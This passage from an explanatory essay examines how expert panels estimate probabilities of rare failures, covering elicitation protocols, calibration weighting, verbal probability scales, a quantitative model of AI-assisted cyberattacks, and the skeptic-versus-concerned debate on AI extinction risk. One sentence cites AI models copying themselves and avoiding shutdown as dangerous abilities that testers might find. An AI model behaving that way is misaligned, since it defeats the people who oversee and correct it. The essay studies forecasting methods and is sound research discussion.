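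This weakens the case for quantifying everything as well as the case for screening. If the family asks about its ten minor scenarios in one question, the experts will probably give them too little probability. If it asks about each separately, the experts' reluctance to write very small numbers could inflate the sum. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, which rules out the worst layouts but doesn't identify a correct one. If the panel is large enough, half the experts could get a coarse list and half a fine one. The gap between their totals would roughly measure how much the layout matters.

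### Three ways to elicit the numbers

Hanea, Hemming and Nane compare three widely used protocols for getting probabilities from a panel. In all three, experts first write down their estimates privately, but the protocols differ in what happens next.

| | IDEA | Sheffield (SHELF) | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion after the first estimates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final estimates | Second private estimates | One distribution from the group | First private estimates |
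| How they become one answer | Weighted or plain average | Agreement through discussion | Average weighted by test scores |

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and answer it alone, discuss their reasons, and then answer alone again. The analyst averages the second answers. For each quantity, experts usually give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and then how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Thinking about the extremes first should keep them from fixing on one number, though Hanea, Hemming and Nane consider this a sensible intuition that researchers haven't tested enough.

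Under the Sheffield framework, a facilitator leads a discussion in which the group works toward a single probability distribution it can accept as a summary of its knowledge. If the group can't agree, the analyst may average the members' views.

Roger Cooke's method uses a test instead of discussion. Alongside the real questions, experts answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each question, they typically give a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 95 percent chance of falling below. Over 20 such questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. An expert whose range misses it ten times is overconfident and scores badly. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always answered "between 0 and 100 percent"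 would never be wrong but would provide no useful information.

The two scores determine each expert's weight. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a failure at 1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. The plain average is 3 percent, but if the first expert has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the weighted average is 1.8 percent. The analyst needs calibration questions that resemble the real ones, and these are hard to find for failures that have never happened. Practitioners have also mostly used the method for measurable quantities and rarely for the probabilities of events.

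Smith and colleagues used a simpler form of weighting at Lake Bryde. Their ten experts averaged 0.40 on a scale where a perfect expert would score 1. Most of the experts wrongly agreed that a local banksia shrub regrows only from seed after a fire, and the organizers would have had no way of noticing this error without the test questions.

The wording of a question matters under every protocol. Hanea, Hemming and Nane recommend asking about frequencies where possible, as the family did when it asked about 10,000 absences. An expert can then sensibly give a range, because the true frequency could be higher or lower than the best guess. A range around the probability of an event that can happen only once has no clear meaning, so they suggest using only the best guess in later calculations. Experts who struggle with very small numbers can instead judge how much more or less likely a failure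 is than a base case, a well-defined situation with an estimated frequency.

### Modeling cyberattacks that use AI

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published a method that combines most of these steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) aims to estimate how much harm language models add to an existing danger, and its authors have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

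Murray and colleagues begin with 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states, and targets include banks, hospitals and power grids. The researchers remove unrealistic combinations, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military target, and favor ones that have been common in the past or in which a language model would help most. They also include a few new kinds of attack. Cybersecurity experts check the choices.

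Each remaining scenario becomes a small equation:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $6 million. Keeping the factors separate shows how much of the increase comes from more attempts and how much from a higher success rate.

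The chance of success itself depends on a chain of steps. When an attacker has to complete every step, the model multiplies the steps' probabilities. When any one of several independent routes would be enough, it uses the same formula as for the freezer. A third rule covers mutually exclusive routes. For example, an attacker might smuggle data out through disguised network traffic, with a 40 percent chance of success, or through an insider with a USB stick, with a 20 percent chance, but trying both would risk exposure. Treating these routes as independent would give a 52 percent chance of success, but the attacker has to choose one, so the true chance can't exceed 40 percent.

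Murray and colleagues stop dividing a scenario once an expert could estimate each step. Narrow steps are easier to judge and to match with tests of what AI models can do. But experts who judge a narrow step may each picture a different way of carrying it out, so their combined answers may not match any attack that could really happen. A list of routes will also leave out some that an expert judging the whole step would have allowed for without thinking about it.

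To estimate the effect of AI, the analysts ask experts questions such as "If this is the hardest coding task that a model can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group using the model could write the malware?" Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, following the IDEA protocol. A risk model with 20 uncertain factors needs about 100 answers, each with a best guess and a range, and the experts revisit them after discussion. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save time, the analysts skip steps that already succeed more than 85 percent of the time without AI, because AI can't raise those rates much. They have also tried using a language model to play five cybersecurity experts, and its estimates came close to those of one of two groups of human experts.

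The analysts tested their expert review by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to every altered probability. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the original probabilities were right.

A computer then combines the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges. Each round uses values from only one expert, because two experts may have imagined quite different attacks, so one's estimate for the first step may not fit the other's for the second. The final spread includes both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues caution that it probably understates the risk where a few attacks cause most of the damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average.

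Murray and colleagues had a standard way to allow for routes they hadn't listed. Models of this kind can include a "leak" term, which works like a residual category within the formula:

P = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏(1 − pᵢ)

In the freezer example, a leak of 2 percent would represent the ten minor scenarios and raise the total from 3.5 to 5.4 percent. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they left out some routes. If their other numbers are right, setting the leak to zero makes each scenario's chance of success at least slightly too low.

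Murray and colleagues' method doesn't estimate the total risk from all cyberattacks. They found that experts could estimate only very detailed scenarios, which left time for fewer of them. Their selection also favors attacks that have been common in the past, a bias they consider acceptable for forecasts covering the next 12 months. Comparing the results with a limit on total risk therefore requires an estimate of how much of that risk the chosen scenarios represent.

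## Why agreement on causes need not bring agreement on numbers

Two engineers studying a type of water pump select the same three failure scenarios from a shared list and rank them in the same order. The analyst then asks them how likely each scenario is compared with a base case, a broken drive shaft, which stops about one pump in a million each year.

| Scenario | First engineer | Second engineer |
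|---|---|---|
| Seal leaks | 2 times the base case | 20 times |
| Valve sticks | 1 time | 10 times |
| Sensor fails | 0.5 times | 5 times |
| Total failures per million pumps per year | 3.5 | 35 |

Kendall's W for these two rankings is 1, the highest possible value. Both engineers also attribute 57 percent of the risk to the seal, 29 percent to the valve and 14 percent to the sensor. An owner who only wants to know what to repair first can follow either of them. But if a safety rule allows ten failures per million pumps per year, the pump passes on the first engineer's figures and fails on the second's.

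A ranking records only order, but it does limit the total once somebody puts a number on the top entry. If the largest of n scenarios has probability p₁, none of the others can exceed it, so

p₁ ≤ total ≤ n × p₁

Two experts who agree on the ranking of three scenarios and on the probability of the first can therefore differ in their totals by at most a factor of three, but with 13 scenarios they could differ by up to a factor of 13. When the list is short, an analyst with limited time should spend most of it on the top entry. In the freezer example, the electrician and the repairer differed as much on the door as on their totals.

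Using a base case doesn't remove the problem, and it can add another misunderstanding. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes a study for the Australian Department of Defence in which some questions asked for ratios. Experts seemed unsure whether to compare A with B or B with A. Someone who thought a failure was ten times as likely as the base case could write either 10 or 0.1, so two people with the same opinion could appear to differ by a factor of 100. In the next round, the team asked for numbers of cases instead.

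### Different records

Experts' experience can lead them to rank causes correctly but misjudge how often each one occurs. Suppose the freezer repairer based his estimates on his service calls. People who find the freezer door open usually throw out the food and shut the door without calling him, so he would hear about few of these cases. If he also missed most tripped breakers and dead compressors, his three figures would all be too low but could still be in the right order.

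Both pump engineers might be using accurate records. The first counted only pumps built since a redesign and found one failure in about 286,000 pump-years, or 3.5 per million. The second counted only pumps built before the redesign, because they have been running long enough to wear out, and found 7 failures in 200,000 pump-years, or 35 per million. The engineers disagree about whether the old pumps are a fair guide to the new ones, but their selection sheets would not show this.

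The tenfold gap is also uncertain because it is based on so few failures. The usual 95 percent range is about 0.1 to 20 per million for the newer pumps and 14 to 72 for the older ones. These ranges overlap slightly, so part of the disagreement may be due to chance.

Earthquake specialists have this trouble even when they share their data. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) summarizes guidance on estimating how often strong shaking will hit a site, such as a nuclear plant. Engineers usually call the guidance SSHAC, after the committee that wrote it. The committee notes that specialists often interpret the limited earthquake record quite differently. Specialists don't yet understand well what causes large earthquakes in the eastern United States, where they are very uncommon. But when the committee reviewed past hazard studies, it concluded that their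 results commonly differed because of how analysts had run the studies, rather than because of technical differences.

An analyst can find out which records an expert is using by asking, with each estimate, how many failures the expert has in mind and how many years of operation they came from. An expert who can't supply either number may still know something useful, but the rest of the panel should know that the estimate isn't based on a count of failures.

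### "Serious possibility"

Experts can also approve the same sentence and attach very different numbers to it. In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility." About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and a board of senior analysts had overseen the text.

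Sherman Kent of the CIA sat on the board. Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. It was the office's twenty-ninth such estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed on the earlier ones.

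Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent this. "Probable" would mean about 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7 percent, give or take 5. They cut the scale from eleven grades to five because the evidence behind most estimates could not support finer distinctions. Some colleagues objected that the scale gave ordinary language a false precision. Kent called these opponents "poets," but admitted that they had one strong argument, that many readers would ignore the definitions anyway.

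Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how readers use such definitions. They showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports containing words such as "likely" and "very unlikely," and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. They scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the official range by the full span the two ranges covered. "Very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20 percent, so an answer of 1 to 15 percent overlaps it by 10 points out of a span of 19, a match of 53 percent.

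The average match was 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent when the official range appeared in brackets after the word. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of these data, cites another experiment, with 1,202 people, in which numerical ranges also worked better than words alone. A panel that wants to use words should therefore print the numbers beside them on every form, rather than in a glossary at the back of the instructions, which people probably won't read.

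For rare failures, even a printed scale may be too coarse. The lowest grade on Kent's scale extends down to about 2 percent, so it can't separate a failure expected once in 1,000 years from one expected once in a million years. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a risk of 10 percent on average. Dam engineers work with failures thousands of times less likely than that, so two of them could agree that a failure is "rare" while differing about its probability far more than Kent's colleagues did.

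### Whether experts should try to agree

Some methodologists think an elicitation should not aim at agreement. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, write that "the process by which experts come to agree is the scientific method itself." Analysts turn to experts because research hasn't settled a question, and a two-day meeting can't settle it either. Experts who agree by the end of the meeting may have done so only out of fatigue or politeness.

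Cooke and Goossens would instead have the panel agree on a procedure for combining its estimates before anyone sees a result. The analyst must publish the data, test the experts on questions with known answers, use a rule that rewards honest answers, and avoid prejudging anyone. Members don't have to personally believe the combined estimate, but a member who rejects it afterward has to show that the study broke one of these conditions or another necessary condition that nobody had mentioned.

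This works only if the analyst can find suitable test questions. Cooke and Goossens argue that any subject with real experts has some relevant measurements. For example, researchers don't poison people to measure a substance's toxicity, but they have data on other species. For the pump, an analyst could ask about parts that fail often enough for the failures to be counted. However, someone who judges one-in-100 failures well may not do as well with one-in-a-million failures. Where no test questions seem relevant, Cooke and Goossens accept that the analyst has to choose a different goal.

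The SSHAC committee does seek a kind of consensus, but an undemanding one. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things that experts might agree on:

- the same value or the same model
- the same probability distribution
- a distribution that fairly represents the panel
- a distribution that fairly represents the whole informed scientific community

They aim for the last, which they think may be the easiest to reach because nobody has to change their mind about the science. Each expert first gives a personal interpretation and then estimates how the wider community would see the question. The two pump engineers could keep their figures of 3.5 and 35 and still agree that specialists' estimates run from about 3 to 40.

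The committee adopted this goal partly to deal with outliers. In one past study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 1/5. If the panel, including the outlier, agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would support it, the study's leader can give it a weight of 1/100.

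Even then, one extreme estimate can dominate an average. Suppose one of five experts gives a probability of 1 and the other four give 0.001. The equally weighted average is about 0.2. If the first expert's weight is only 1/100, the average is 0.011, and more than nine-tenths of that still comes from that expert's estimate. Readers would need to see the separate estimates to know this.

Cooke and Goossens class the weight of 1/100 as a census because it depends on how many specialists hold a view, not on how well they judge. Popularity was a poor guide at Oroville, where nearly everyone accepted the geologist's opinion of the rock. Budnitz and colleagues partly address this problem by calling an expert an outlier only if the estimate is far from the others and the expert can't support it with solid data or reasoning. Someone who had brought the drilling records to the Oroville meeting should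 therefore have kept full weight. But the other experts decide whether the support is solid, so this safeguard is weakest when they all share a mistake.

People who defend comparing causes before numbers often care more about finding out where experts differ than about agreement. Budnitz and colleagues advise the panel's leader to separate disagreements about hypotheses, data, the values of particular quantities, and the range of uncertainty. They add that discussing each disagreement separately may bring experts closer together, though that isn't the purpose.

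Researchers who have worked with their opponents report similar benefits. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Clark and Tetlock surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 joint projects with proponents of rival theories. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Some of these had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. All 29 had completed a collaboration, so the survey leaves out projects that collapsed.

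However, comparing selections exposes only some disagreements. The pump engineers' sheets are identical. Kent's board went over its text together but discovered a fourfold difference in what its members meant only when someone asked for odds. Asking for rough numbers early could therefore help experts find such disagreements sooner. They could write a private estimate to the nearest power of ten beside each selection, and the analyst could withhold these until the panel had discussed its reasons. The pump engineers' sheets would then have differed, with "one in a million" beside the seal on one and "one in 100,000" on the other.

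### Forecasts for an unfamiliar aircraft

The Australian study that had trouble with ratios also tested whether pooling and discussion make estimates more accurate. The defense department was considering an aircraft that Australia had never flown, which Hemming and colleagues call the "Skua." Foreign air forces had loss records for it, and engineers and other specialists judged how Australia's losses would differ. Typically, they were told how many aircraft a foreign force would lose because of, say, inexperienced crews, and estimated how many Australia would lose for the same reason.

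Nobody could check those answers, so the researchers also asked questions whose true answers they could find out, 14 of which were usable. Experts gave a range for each, and the researchers adjusted the ranges to represent 90 percent confidence. A reliable expert's ranges should contain the true answer to about 13 of the 14 questions, but the typical expert's contained it for five (36 percent).

When the researchers averaged nine experts' distributions with equal weight, the resulting ranges contained 13 of the 14 true answers. Part of this improvement came from the group's ranges being about twice as wide as a typical individual's, but the group's best estimates were also more accurate than those of at least eight of the nine members. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise showed any overall relation to performance, so the department could not have done as well by asking its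 most senior engineer.

The experts then discussed the questions at a workshop and answered again in private. Eight of the nine improved their ranges, typically capturing two or three more true answers, and seven improved their best estimates. Six of the nine still failed the study's test of statistical accuracy. The group average changed little because its ranges had contained 13 of the 14 answers before the workshop. Pooling the experts' first answers had already corrected most of their overconfidence.

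Discussion also improved the questions. The experts had read one question in two equally valid ways, so the researchers split it in two. They noticed the ambiguity only after everyone had given their first estimates, which is another reason to collect rough estimates early.

Weighting the experts by their test scores made the ranges narrower and kept them just as reliable. But the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favors the weighted answers. The sample was also small. Of the 20 experts who completed both rounds, 11 had looked up or already knew at least one test answer. The spreadsheet included links to the sources, with instructions not to open them, but some experts mistook the links for recommended reading.

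All the experts answered questions about the same list of causes and were still badly overconfident. The study had no comparison group without such a list, so it can't show whether the list made them more or less accurate.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In 2022, specialists and "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record of predicting events, spent four months discussing threats to human survival in a tournament that rewarded them for persuasive arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about artificial intelligence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

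In April and May 2023, many of the same researchers tried again with 22 people, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The researchers chose 11 who were skeptical of the danger from AI, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned, all specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The main forecast was the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or start a collapse lasting at least a million years.

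| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

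The two groups' forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of 250 at the start and about 170 at the end. Debate contributed little to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100. But like the pump engineers, they started from different records. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. There is no count of past cases that both groups would accept as a starting point.

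The two groups also disagreed about causes. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four differences: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, which compares the two sides' reasoning in several AI debates, likewise finds that optimists and pessimists about human survival differ mainly over causal mechanisms and forecasts. Both sides can accept "AI causes a catastrophe" as an entry on a list while imagining different steps behind it, because the entry is a label, like "Dam overtopping due to gate failure."

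Moderate differences over several steps can multiply into a large gap in the result. If the catastrophe required four steps and the concerned group thought each one 3.6 times as likely as the skeptics did, the two groups' final probabilities would differ by a factor of 3.6⁴, or about 168, which is almost exactly the gap that remained after eight weeks. Real disagreements won't be spread so evenly across the steps, but a person could find each of the other side's four estimates fairly reasonable and still think their conclusion absurd.

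The participants found questions whose answers could bring their forecasts closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but were willing to change their forecasts after a real demonstration. If AI progressed for years without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less. The researchers expected the answer to close about 1.2 points, or 5 percent, of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents.

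*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 2025 article, reports further results from the same researchers. Its abstract, on the Wharton School's page about co-author Philip Tetlock, covers two such collaborations and reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates.

Karger and colleagues suggest that disagreement may have persisted in the earlier tournament because people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. But people who already know the main arguments also have little reason to change their forecasts when they hear them again. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from unchanged forecasts alone.

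The result may not carry over to an ordinary panel either. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they strongly disagreed, and recruited the concerned group through the study's funder and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Engineers chosen for their knowledge of pumps would have less personal stake in the answer. The Australian experts could also expect to learn how they had done on the test questions, while a forecaster in 2023 was unlikely to see how 2100 turned out.

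### Smaller questions and a missing comparison

A panel stuck on a total can break it into smaller questions. Meyer and Booker cite experiments in which this made answers more accurate, and simple arithmetic shows when to expect it. Suppose an engineer who guesses the probability of a seal leak directly is typically wrong by a factor of 10. The engineer could instead estimate three steps (the seal wears, the inspector misses it, the backup seal fails) and multiply them. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of f, the typical error in the product is

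f^√3 if the three errors are independent

f³ if they all lean the same way

When f is 3, the first formula gives an error factor of about 6.7, which is better than the direct guess's factor of 10. The second gives 27, which is much worse. To beat the direct guess, each step has to be accurate to within a factor of about 3.8 if the errors are independent, and about 2.2 if they are all in the same direction. An engineer who is pessimistic about everything will therefore gain less from answering smaller questions than one whose errors are independent.

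Splitting an estimate into smaller questions can be useful even if it doesn't make the overall estimate more accurate. If the two pump engineers agree about the inspector and the backup seal but differ tenfold on how often seals wear, someone can open a few dozen old pumps to check the seals for wear.

The Australian researchers tested pooling and discussion, and the AI researchers tested argument between opponents. Neither study compared panels that listed and selected causes first with panels that estimated probabilities straight away, so this evidence does not show that listing and selecting causes makes a panel's probabilities more accurate.

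Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign panels of engineers to one of the two procedures and ask them to estimate equipment failure rates that the researchers know but the engineers don't. The panels that skip the list would need as much time to think as the others, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra time rather than the list.

The researchers would have to measure error as well as agreement. Suppose the true rate is 20 failures per million. Two engineers who estimate the rate directly give 5 and 80, and two who first work through a list give 60 and 70. The second pair agree far more closely, but their combined estimate is less accurate. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, is 20 for the first pair and about 65 for the second.
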